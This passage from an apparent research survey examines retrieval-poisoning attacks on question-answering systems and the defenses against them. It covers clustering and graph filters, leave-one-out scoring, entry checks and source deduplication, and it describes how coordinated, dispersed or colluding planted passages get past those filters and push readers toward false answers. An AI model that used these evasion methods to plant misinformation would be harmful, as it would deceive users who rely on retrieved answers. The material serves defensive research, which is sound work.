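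Li and colleagues found that in 80 percent of the clean questions on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy, the only supporting passages came from a single source and formed the group that the filter removed. Near-copies accounted for 1 percent of the losses, so deleting duplicates first would have helped little. On HotpotQA, always removing a group lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points and reduced ASR from 73.5 to 30.9 percent. The researchers attribute the smaller loss to how the honest evidence is arranged, so operators have to measure the loss on their own collections.

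Removing a false answer also does not ensure that the reader gives the correct one. Among 1,945 questions on which the undefended reader had given the target answer, always removing a group led to a correct answer for 21.0 percent. The reader still gave the target answer for 12.2 percent, abstained on 6.0 percent, and gave a different wrong answer for 60.8 percent. The prompt may have contributed to these other wrong answers, because it asked for a short answer and did not mention declining.

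Replacing the deleted passages with the most relevant ones from further down the keyword ranking raised correct answers to 40.2 percent and lowered target answers to 8.3 percent. But in this test the researchers had inserted the planted passages directly among the candidates, so the lower ranks contained none. If an attacker had planted extra passages in the collection, some of those could be chosen as replacements. In a harder test that forced the deleted passages back in among the replacements, the attack success rate was 75.9 percent.

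### Honest passages about one fact also cluster

The threshold mode depends on attacked questions scoring higher than honest ones. A standard measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked question scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Across seven embedding models, CoordGuard's AUC was between 0.657 and 0.740, so an honest question outscored an attacked one about a quarter to a third of the time.

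No threshold can separate the two cases cleanly when the scores overlap this much. Raising the threshold from the 80th to the 95th percentile of honest scores increased clean accuracy from 31.5 to 33.0 percent but also increased ASR from 33.1 to 44.4 percent. Better embeddings can't be relied on to fix this, because a model that places planted passages closer together may do the same to honest passages about the same fact.

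CoordGuard also does not measure whether passages agree on an answer. Li and colleagues tested this by giving each of the three planted passages a different wrong answer. Groups formed on 94.4 percent of questions, compared with 92.1 percent when all three gave the same answer. Embeddings evidently capture a passage's topic much better than the answer it supports. Three passages that date the Tarn Bridge to different years may therefore look as suspicious as three that all date it to 1934.

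Planted passages that supported one false answer with incompatible stories fooled the undefended reader more often than ordinary planted passages did, but the attack success rate (ASR) against CoordGuard stayed at about 15 percent. ASR rose from 17.9 to 38.3 percent when the attacker planted five passages instead of three for the five places in the context, because the planted group had few or no honest passages to stand out from.

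### TrustRAG and the reader's memory

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines clustering with the language model's internal knowledge. The first stage divides the passages into two clusters using K-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centers. The filter discards a cluster whose passages are very similar, but it also checks how much wording they share, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a single planted one.

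In the second stage, the reader writes a short passage from memory and checks it for conflicts with the remaining passages. It then answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. The table gives ASR in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, with k = 5. The first column is the number of passages the attacker added for each question.

| Planted passages | No defense | Clustering only | Both stages |
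|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 50 | 9 |
| 2 | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 98 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 | 98 | 6 | 2 |

Clustering worked well against several planted passages but poorly against a single one, and the second stage closed most of that gap. However, this reader could answer 70 percent of the questions correctly without any passages, so its memory was a good check on what it retrieved, and it could still answer many questions after the filter had removed most of the evidence.

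TrustRAG did worse on questions that the reader usually could not answer from memory. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the reader answered only 15.5 percent of questions correctly from memory alone. With TrustRAG's first stage, clustering, ASR was 31.3 percent and clean accuracy was 29.9 percent. Adding the second stage lowered ASR only to 27.0 percent and reduced clean accuracy to 21.7 percent. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, whose content is fictional, so the reader has to rely on retrieved passages. With no attack, the filter removed 91.48 percent of the passages, and accuracy fell from 29.13 to 5.79 percent.

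K-means contributes to such losses because it divides the passages into two clusters even when none are poisoned. Zhou and colleagues found that, on questions with no poisoned passages, clustering without the check on wording discarded about half of the passages. Adding the check reduced the loss to between 12 and 33 percent, depending on the question set and the embedding model.

### When the planted group looks most reliable

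Some filters that compare passages still favor the ones that fit together. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, assume that a planted passage resembles the question closely and the honest passages less so. Their method retrieves ten passages and lets each pass part of its score to the others in proportion to their similarity. It repeats this until the scores settle, much as PageRank ranks web pages by their links, and gives the top five to the reader. One version subtracts a penalty for closeness to the question, so that the weight of a link is

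w(i, j) = max(S(i, j) − α[s(i) + s(j)], 0),

where α sets the size of the penalty.

With GPT-3.5 as the reader and one *PoisonedRAG* passage per question, the attack success rate on Natural Questions fell from 55.7 to 26.1 percent when the method compared embeddings. It fell to 13.5 percent with a measure based on shared words, and to 3 percent when that measure included the penalty. This case suits the method best because a lone planted passage gets little support from the others. Zheng and colleagues retrieve extra passages to keep planted ones from forming a majority.

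Several planted passages can support one another. With α at 0.5, the invented similarities for the Tarn Bridge give link weights of 0.075 to 0.11 between the planted passages and only 0.03 between the archive and the newspaper. The penalty removes all links between the planted and honest passages, but the planted ones still pass scores to one another and do not fall in the ranking.

When Li and colleagues reran GRADA against three planted passages, the attack success rate was between 24.5 and 35.2 percent, compared with 15.3 percent for CoordGuard on the same questions. GRADA's rate was highest when relevance to the question counted most in the ranking. They describe their version as combining the graph score with relevance, without penalizing relevance, so the result may not apply to the version of GRADA that worked best against a single planted passage.

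To avoid deleting useful text, *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes a passage only when two filters both flag it. One examines how passages cluster. The other uses a language model to compare the people, things and relations in each passage with those in ten documents the researchers had verified by hand. The researchers describe the clustering filter as excluding passages packed too tightly around a center, but their formulas, read literally, mark the loosely packed ones for removal. A language model then checks whether each remaining passage is consistent with the question, the other passages and the model's own knowledge.

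In their tests with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, ASR at the highest poisoning rate was 2.4 percent, close to TrustRAG's 2.7 percent. With a Mistral model, removing the final check raised ASR from 8 to 56 percent, while removing the two filters raised it only to 25 percent. So most of the protection seems to come from the final check, which depends partly on what the model learned in training.

The rerun by Li and colleagues used a simpler rule that split the passages into two clusters and kept the more self-consistent one. The attack success rate was 40.7 percent, because the more consistent cluster was often the planted one. The rule would also fail on the Tarn Bridge example, where the three forged passages that give 1934 agree with each other more closely than the archive entry and the newspaper article do. The filter would keep the forgeries and discard the genuine sources.

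### Wider retrieval before filtering

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten passages instead of five, so that the language model still has some to use after the filter removes a suspicious group. It first deletes near-copies, then finds each passage's distance to its nearest neighbor, sorts these distances and places a cutoff in the middle of the largest gap. It merges passages into groups up to that cutoff, but merges nothing if the cutoff exceeds a limit set on honest data. Finally, it removes the most suspicious group of three or more passages, judged by relevance, size and compactness.

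The table shows what each part contributes on HotpotQA, with three planted passages and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model as the reader. All figures are percentages except the number of passages.

| Method | Passages retrieved | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 5 | 76 | 22 |
| No defense | 10 | 74 | 26 |
| Group removal | 5 | 8 | 60 |
| Full GuardRAG | 10 | 3 | 86 |

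Removing the group stopped most of the target answers, and retrieving more passages mainly restored correct ones. Retrieving more passages without a filter made little difference. The minimum group size prevents the filter from deleting pairs of honest passages, as CoordGuard can, but it also lets two planted passages through.

These filters can also remove honest passages that agree with each other. GuardRAG's clean accuracy was 90 percent on ordinary passages and did not change when the researchers added near-copies of correct passages, because the method deletes copies first. When they added honest paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72 percent, and the filter removed an average of 3.56 passages per question as a suspicious group. A fact that many writers have reported in their own words can therefore be more likely to be filtered out than one that many sites have copied. Jiao and colleagues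 and Jung and colleagues both found that attacks designed to disperse their passages weaken such filters.

### Removing one passage at a time

A filter can also look for the passage that has the most influence on the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, first train a retriever to rank false passages lower. The reader then answers once with all the passages and once more with each passage left out. The suspicion score of passage i is

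A(i) = 1 − s(i) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔH(i)),

where s(i) is now the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH(i) is how much the reader's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The filter deletes the passage with the highest score. With five passages, this takes six answers before the final one.

In tests on Natural Questions with at most one planted passage per question, this reduced the attack success rate to zero. However, the attacks were weak, succeeding at most about 10 percent of the time even without a defense.

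Several planted passages can hide one another's influence. If the reader answers 1934 from all five passages about the Tarn Bridge, it may still answer 1934 when any one of the three planted passages is removed, because the other two remain. All three then get low scores. But removing the archive entry takes away some of the evidence against 1934 and could make the reader more certain of that date. The second term would then raise the archive entry's score, and the filter might delete a genuine passage.

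Removing one of three planted passages would probably rarely change the answer, because the third added little to ASR in Li and colleagues' controlled test. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose repeating the procedure after each deletion. They have not yet measured how well that works, and the first deletion could still remove the wrong passage.

### Checking documents on entry

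One proposed check tries to stop planted documents before they enter the collection by rejecting any new document that would rank high for too many unrelated questions. Documents aimed at a single question do not trigger it. In Pathak and Sharma (2026), *Coverage Is Not Containment*, ten such documents, each of which passed the check, filled the top ten places. A Qwen reader given these documents repeated the planted claim for 88 percent of the targeted questions.

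Checking new documents as a batch catches crude campaigns, but honest people also upload batches of documents on one narrow subject. Pathak and Sharma express the limit as an inequality:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance between attack batches and honest ones, is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. This holds for any check that uses only the new documents and a fixed set of test questions.

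To estimate how much the two kinds of batch differ, the researchers trained a classifier on features of whole batches. It separated attacks perfectly from ordinary documents, but only because the attacks lay in less crowded parts of the embedding space. Against honest batches in similar parts of the space, its AUC was 0.46, no better than chance. On a mixture of honest uploads that included such batches, it caught 4.2 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. These matched batches were partly artificial, because the researchers made them by shifting the embeddings of real documents on one topic. The inequality is proved, but the claim that TV is close to zero in practice rests on experiments like this one.

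In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, a detector that also observed which questions retrieved the new documents caught every attack at the same false-alarm rate. Honest documents appeared in the results for many questions, while planted ones appeared almost only for the targeted question. The signal is weaker when many people ask that question. The detector could also flag honest pages on obscure subjects, because a new page about the Tarn Bridge might be relevant to only one question that anyone asks.

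## Counting origins instead of passages

Deleting a whole group of similar passages can leave the reader with no evidence for a true claim. A less drastic defense keeps one passage from each origin, so copies don't add support for a claim or cause it to be removed. For the Tarn Bridge, the three passages that give 1934 would count as one. The hard part is finding out which passages share an origin.

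### How much of the news is copied

Metales and colleagues found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 news articles had near-copies. The articles came from 6,877 outlets and dated from 2017 to 2019. Their detector split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. Two articles from different outlets counted as near-copies if at least 60 percent of the sequences found in either article appeared in both. The detector estimated this share using MinHash, which compares short numerical fingerprints, and joined near-copies into chains.

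Most of the 12,243 chains involved only two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten. The true rate of copying is probably higher than 18.9 percent, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the full collection and many articles' partners were missing from it.

The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 31 came from licensed content, press releases and republished articles. The other 27 were errors, in which different stories shared a login page, a paywall notice or other standard text. Removing such text raised the share of correct links from 82 to 97 percent and barely changed the overall rate of copying.

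When the researchers removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30 percent from each of 200 articles, the detector still linked 92 percent of them to their originals. But when phi4 rewrote the same articles in different words, keeping every fact, name and number, the detector linked none. It also linked none of the rewrites by Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### New names as a sign of new reporting

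A rewrite changes the words but usually keeps the names and figures. A reporter who covers the same event separately tends to find another witness or another number. Metales and colleagues therefore measure how much of a later report r is absent from an earlier report o:

N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|,

where E is the set of names, dates, numbers and quotations in a report. If a later article about the bridge contains ten such items and eight of them are in the earlier one, N is 0.2. The test flags the later report as a copy when N is below 0.4.

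| Later report | Median N | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |
| Another journalist's report from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |

The test is good at catching machine rewrites of one article but often misses ordinary dependence, because a journalist who works from a press release usually adds names and figures that make the result look like independent reporting. The test also does not account for what a report asserts, although reports that contain the same name can contradict each other, as in "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied".

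Embedding similarity to the original was nearly as high for confirmed independent reports of an event as for rewrites. Similarly, CoordGuard's embeddings captured the topic of a passage better than its answer. An older method that compares texts by their rarer words separated rewrites from a larger set of independent reports about as well as the new test did.

### Showing one report from each chain

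Metales and colleagues then combined the two detectors. They worked with a model that keeps learning from the news, in which a second language model, the judge, decides which claims to accept. Like a RAG reader, the judge has to weigh several reports of one claim, though it does not answer questions.

They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real articles. Each copied false claim appeared in a real chain of reprints from at least 11 outlets, and each rewritten false claim appeared in a network of ten phi4 rewrites of one article. The detectors processed the reports in order of publication. A report joined an existing chain if it matched an earlier report by wording or by the new-entity test, and otherwise started a new chain. The judge then saw either all the reports or only the earliest one from each chain. The table gives the percentage of claims the judge accepted.

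| Judge and reports shown | True claims | Copied lies | Rewritten lies | Rewritten lies with invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 |
| phi4, one per chain | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2, all | 34 | 56 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

This was a large gain for phi4, although its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Llama 3.2's fell by about ten points, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims. Removing copies helps less when the judge already accepts a claim after a single report. In an earlier simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 75 percent of copied lies, and still accepted 65 percent when it saw one report per chain.

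The result for copied lies is partly circular, since Metales and colleagues had used the same text detector to find those chains. The results for rewrites do not have this problem, but the claims were still inserted artificially, and the judge read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim.

Counting chains without a judge worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim found in two chains accepted only half of the true claims, since half of them came from a single chain, and it accepted 45 percent of the rewritten lies with invented details. One missed copy is enough to pass such a rule. If a detector catches each copy with probability 0.92, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is

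1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57,

and the chance grows with every copy the attacker adds. Real misses were less damaging because they clustered. Among 20 networks of plain rewrites, the new-entity test missed at least one copy in 15 percent, compared with the 46 percent that independent misses would have produced. Some articles seem to be harder to link than others, however often phi4 rewrites them.

### How grouping changes a model's answer

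A system that groups passages by origin can make a false split, treating one origin as several, or a false merge, treating several origins as one. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured how each error affects four small open-weight models. They supplied the same 160 words of evidence for one answer, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. A record is a separately labelled piece of text in the prompt.

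Splitting a single document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10.3 to 32.7 points, depending on the model and the question set. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9.1 to 31.8 points. Some of this came from the extra labels and punctuation around four records. When both versions had the same six labelled slots, some of them empty, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. All 16 effects were still in the expected direction, although four were small enough to be due to chance.

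A system that divides a long article into several passages can therefore increase the article's influence even if nobody has copied it. The passages can be merged again without discarding most of them. Adding a document's other 120 words to its first 40, within one record, raised the probability of the supported answer by 2.9 to 29.8 points. Liu and colleagues therefore delete exact copies and join what remains of each group, whereas Metales and colleagues show only the earliest report from each chain and lose any information that later reports add.

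The right grouping also depends on the claim. A newspaper might take the bridge's opening date from the archive but interview an engineer about its design. The newspaper and the archive then share an origin for the date but not for the design.

Liu and colleagues also tested a simulated marketing campaign for 48 pairs of invented products. One set of four texts restated the same three-fact brief in different genres, and another set of four drew on separate laboratory, user, endurance and service data. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of presenting each set as four records instead of one.

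| Model | Four texts from one campaign | Four texts from separate origins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 | +5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | +3.0 |

Three of the four models gave the campaign more weight when its texts appeared separately. But Qwen3-8B gave separate evidence slightly less weight, on average, when it appeared in separate records. The effect depended heavily on order, with a gain of 41.4 points in one order and a loss of 49.9 in the reverse. Correct grouping controls what a model receives, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will weigh it sensibly.

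### Why text alone is not enough

Liu and colleagues prove that a program can always recover shared origins from text if and only if any two situations that produce the same texts also have the same grouping of origins. Short factual claims break this condition because, as Bara also argued, a copy and an independent report can have the same wording. Better language models would not remove this limit, because the information is missing from the text.

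Similarity can still help when different origins produce different content. In the campaign test, MinHash and exact matching detected none of the 96 groups that shared a brief. A small embedding model detected all of them without merging any separate origins. The task suited the embedding model because the texts came from fixed templates and the separate origins supplied different kinds of facts. Honest sources for the date of the bridge, however, would all supply the same fact.

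The missing information has to come from elsewhere. Metales and colleagues suggest using agency credits, outlet ownership records, publication times and shared errors, as journalists do. Some of these are easy to forge. Kawada and Kellis point out that if a model learns where evidence came from only through text, anyone who controls that text can claim the same origin. A system should therefore attach its own record of where it obtained a page instead of relying on the page's text.

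### Telling a model to count each source once

Even correct information about origins may not affect the answer. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical trials, which often produce several papers each. In one example, GPT-5.5 had the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When asked whether a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial was the independent evidence, it chose correctly in all ten attempts. But in separate calls that asked it to weigh the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration all five times.

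The same happened with two other treatments. In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence by trial. The model had made the error in four of five attempts, but now made it in none, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Results for other models were mixed. The attempts repeated identical prompts on a few medical topics, so they show that the gap exists but not how common it is.

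Liu and colleagues also found that telling models to discount copies is unreliable. Showing four copies of one text instead of one moved the choices of their four models by 9.2 to 49.0 points. When they labelled the copies and told the models to count records from the same source once, the effect fell by at least five points in only three of eight combinations of model and question set. Deleting the copies before building the prompt removed the effect entirely, because the prompt was then identical to the one without copies.

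Counting each source once is also the wrong rule unless its reports are copies. Shao and colleagues tested how telling models to use only the earliest report from each source affects their answers. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on one another.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and all six reports support it. If the three reports from each source are copies, the six count as two, and the right probability is 0.775. If all six have independent errors, it is 0.976. The instruction gives 0.775 in both cases. Reports from one source can have independent errors, for example when an observatory measures the same quantity three times and each measurement has its own random error.

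The table shows what happened when all the reports were independent. Error is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the exact one.

| Model | Answers that matched the rule, of 744 | Error without instruction | Error with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
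| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.0789 | 0.0648 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already gave almost exactly the right probability. Following the instruction made their answers less accurate, because the rule has an error of 0.0441 on these problems. The loss of accuracy shrank as dependence between the reports grew, and it disappeared when the reports were copies, because the rule is exact in that case.

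Without the instruction, Haiku tended to overcount, giving three copies from one source almost the weight of three independent reports. The instruction therefore cut its error on copies from 0.0312 to 0.0010, although it more than tripled its error on independent reports. The instruction went from harmful to helpful somewhere between a dependence of 0.3 and 0.6.

Luna had the opposite weakness. It often repeated the starting probability given in the prompt and made too little use of the reports. To see why it gained, let q be the model's answer under the instruction, r the rule's output and b the exact probability. The error with the instruction is then

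E[(q − b)²] = E[(r − b)²] + E[(q − r)²] + 2E[(q − r)(r − b)],

where E is the average over problems. For Luna, the three terms are 0.0441, 0.0341 and about −0.0134. The second term is large because Luna followed the rule badly. The third is negative because its departures from the rule tended to be in the direction of the exact probability. Nearly all of its 165 matches were on problems where the rule's output happened to equal the starting probability, so they are not evidence of obedience.

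Whether an operator should use the instruction therefore depends on the model's existing error and on how its sources are related. Shao and colleagues also tried a softer note, in which they told the models that copies add nothing but that different original reports from one source may still contribute. The note never raised the error of these four models by more than 0.0002, but with copies it lowered Haiku's error by only 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the strict rule.

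These prompts contained far more information than a RAG reader gets. With full information, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave almost exactly the right probability on all 998 problems. When the prompts described dependence only in words and withheld the exact settings, Opus 5.5 did so on 319 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 435. Using the earliest report also creates an opening for an attacker who can influence the order in which reports arrive, because the first report decides the source's vote.

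### Outlets that agree on a lie without copying

Suppose two local newspapers agree to report that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1934, and each writes its own article with its own quotations and details, so there is no copy to remove. Metales and colleagues simulated such collusion by inserting the same lie into pairs of real articles that had covered one event independently. Showing one report per chain lowered phi4's acceptance of these lies only from 62 to 61 percent and left Llama 3.2's at 30 percent. The rule that required two chains accepted 99 percent of them.

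Removing copies can even make the accepted claims less reliable in this situation. Llama 3.2 accepted fewer true claims once their honest copies were gone but just as many coordinated lies as before, so the share of lies among the claims it accepted rose from 23 to 30 percent.

Merging reports more aggressively is a poor remedy. In their simulation, Metales and colleagues raised the rate at which the detector wrongly merged independent reports from 5 to 30 percent. Phi4's acceptance of lies from colluding sources fell from 58 to 48 percent, but its acceptance of true claims also fell, from 49 to 42 percent.

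Another approach is to judge sources by their record over many claims. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) split a draft summary into separate claims and determine whether each source supports or contradicts them. They test each source on claims taken from the other documents, so that it cannot choose the claims it is tested on. Two sources earn credit for agreeing on the same claim, minus the rate at which their verdicts agree on different claims, so a source gains nothing by simply supporting everything. The final summary excludes sources with low average scores.

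The method's guarantees assume that sources are independent once the truth of a claim is fixed, and collusion breaks that assumption. If half the claims are true and honest sources judge each one correctly 65 percent of the time, two honest sources agree 54.5 percent of the time on the same claim and 50 percent of the time on different claims. Their score is the difference, 0.045. Two colluders who follow a shared script that supports half the claims at random always agree on the same claim, so their score is 0.5. Among three honest sources and two such colluders, the average score is about 0.02 for an honest source and 0.13 for a colluder. More careful colluders would give false information only about the date of the bridge.

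Many poisoned passages in earlier experiments resemble collusion more than copying. Those in *PoisonedRAG*, for example, had no original article for a detector to find. They share an origin, because the attacker chose the answer they support, but they need not share any text, names or details beyond what the question and answer require.

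## Questions that have several valid answers

Many questions have several right answers, and others have an answer that has changed or that experts dispute. Passages about such questions disagree even without an attack. Voting defenses and filters mostly assume that a question has one right answer and that any passage with a different answer is mistaken or planted.

### Four causes of the same split

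Three retrieved passages may give one answer while a fourth gives another. The table uses invented sets of passages to show four ways this can happen. The last column lists the response that *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) recommends for each type of conflict.

| Cause | Three passages | One passage | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The Tarn Bridge opened in 1934 | It opened in 1931 | Give 1931 and ignore the false date |
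| Ambiguous name | Michael Jordan, the basketball player, was born in 1963 | Michael Jordan, the professor, was born in 1956 | Give both years and say whose they are |
| Outdated fact | 258 people had visited the International Space Station by May 2022 | 279 had visited by March 2024 | Give the newer figure, perhaps mentioning the older one |
| Contested question | The hot dog comes from Frankfurt | It comes from Vienna | Describe the dispute without taking a side |

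Most passages give a wrong answer about the bridge and an outdated one about the space station. Their answer about Michael Jordan is correct but incomplete, and counting passages cannot settle the hot dog question. A reader model therefore cannot determine the appropriate response from the split among passages alone.

Honest disagreement between sources is also common. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) had people check up to ten Google results for each of a set of questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous. For about 25 percent of the questions, the results supported different answers. Only 29 percent of those conflicts had an answer that at least half of the results supported. When the annotators chose between conflicting answers, their most common reason was that most of the results supported one of them, a shortcut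 that many reader models also use.

Cattan and colleagues had experts classify the Google results for 458 questions. They found no conflict for 161 questions, compatible answers that addressed different readings or aspects of the question for 115, conflicting opinions or research findings for 115, outdated information for 62, and misinformation for only five. They chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions do not describe searches in general. Web search engines have also been refined over many years to demote misleading pages, and a company's file store has not.

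The rarity of attacks limits what a suspicious pattern can prove. Suppose that an attacker targets one question in 200, and that a three-to-one split appears for 60 percent of the targeted questions and 10 percent of the others. The probability that a given split comes from an attack is then

0.005 × 0.6 / (0.005 × 0.6 + 0.995 × 0.1) = 0.03.

A defense that deleted the majority in every such split would delete honest passages 97 percent of the time. These rates are assumptions, and a defense that uses information beyond the split can do better.

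### Two people and a planted date

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the question "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" to show how ambiguity and false information can occur together. Their example has four passages:

| Passage | Person | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michael Jeffrey Jordan, basketball player | Born in 1963 |
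| 2 | Michael Irwin Jordan, professor | Born in 1956 |
| 3 | Michael Jeffrey Jordan | Born in 1998 (false) |
| 4 | Jordan, basketball player | Joined the Chicago Bulls in 1984 |

The right answer is 1963 for the player and 1956 for the professor. To reach it, a reader first has to work out whom each passage describes. Passages 1 and 3 give the same full name but different birth years, so at least one of them is wrong. Passage 2 contradicts neither because it is about someone else.

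The reader still has to choose between 1963 and 1998. Wang and colleagues include this example in their prompts to language models, with an explanation for the models to imitate. The explanation rejects 1998 because passage 1 gives 1963, but the same reasoning would also rule out 1963, because passage 3 gives 1998. It also treats passage 4 as useless, although nobody born in 1998 could have joined a team in 1984. A language model probably learned this player's birth year in training, but for an obscure person, an incidental fact like the one in passage 4 might be the only way to identify the false date.

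The answer also has to connect each year to a person. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built a dataset of 36,098 questions to test this. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects that share a name. They looked for two passages that had some wording in common but were about different subjects with the same name, and had a language model write a question that each passage answers differently. They then searched passages about the other subjects with that name for more answers. The questions have 2.92 valid answers on average.

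They sort responses into five categories:

- A complete answer gives every valid answer and says which subject it belongs to.
- A partial answer does this for some of the valid answers.
- An ambiguous answer gives one valid answer without identifying the subject.
- A merged answer gives several without keeping the subjects apart.
- No answer means that the reader declines.

They consider merged answers the most harmful because these can mislead a user into combining facts about different people. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58 percent of questions and Mistral-7B to 43 percent. Without examples, GPT-4's rate was about 20 points lower and Mistral-7B's about 10 points lower. Both are old models, but the gain suggests that part of the failure came from prompts that didn't make clear what kind of answer to give.

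### RAMDocs

Every passage in *AmbigDocs* that answers the question is meant to be genuine, so a reader can score perfectly by accepting all of them. Wang and colleagues made RAMDocs by taking 500 of its questions and adding up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant or poor ones to each. Each question has one to three valid answers, 2.20 on average, each supported by one to three documents. To make a false document, they took another retrieved document and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one of a similar kind. On average, a question comes with 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 support a false one and 1.08 are noise.

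The scoring is strict in that a response is correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false ones. For Michael Jordan, "1963" fails because it omits the professor's birth year, and "1963, 1956 or 1998" fails because it includes the planted year. If a reader has an 80 percent chance of handling each answer correctly, independently of the others, by including valid answers and omitting false ones, it would score only 51 percent (0.8³) on questions with two valid answers and one false one. The scoring is lenient in one respect, since "1963 and 1956" would pass even though *AmbigDocs* would class it as merged.

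Two controlled tests with Llama 3.3 70B separate the effects of uneven support and false documents. For the first, Wang and colleagues chose 200 questions with two valid answers and no false or irrelevant documents. One answer always had a single supporting document, while support for the other rose from one document to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8 points when the model received all the documents in one prompt. They attribute the drop to models favoring the better-supported answer and omitting the other.

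In the second test, each of two valid answers had one supporting document, and Wang and colleagues added up to three documents promoting a false answer. Accuracy fell by 46 points with both a single prompt and a method called Astute RAG. With three false documents, this test closely resembles coordinated poisoning, except that the honest evidence is divided between two answers. An attacker therefore needs fewer passages to win a plurality when a question is ambiguous.

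### One agent for each document

Wang and colleagues also propose a method, MADAM-RAG, that keeps the documents apart at first and then lets the answers influence one another. It uses several copies of one language model, called agents, and works in rounds:

1. Each agent receives the question and a single document, and writes an answer with an explanation.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the agents' responses and writes a combined answer, which may contain several valid answers.
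3. Each agent receives its document again, along with the aggregator's answer and explanation, and can keep or revise its own answer.
4. The aggregator combines the new responses. The process ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

In the first round, the agent with the professor's page answers 1956, no matter how many other documents describe the basketball player. The aggregator can then recognise that 1963 and 1956 belong to different people, while 1963 and 1998 are conflicting claims about the same person. This decision depends on the model's judgment rather than a formula, and the method is not guaranteed to withstand an attack in which most of the documents are planted.

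The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. FaithEval contains questions with conflicting passages but only one right answer.

| Model and method | FaithEval | *AmbigDocs* | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, single prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, single prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
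| Qwen2.5 72B, Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, single prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG did best in every comparison, but on RAMDocs it gained only 1.8 to 5.8 points over a single prompt. With Llama, about 69 percent of the answers it gave on RAMDocs were correct. It also needs more calls to the language model. With five documents, each round takes five agent calls and one aggregator call, for a total of up to 18 calls, compared with one for a single prompt.

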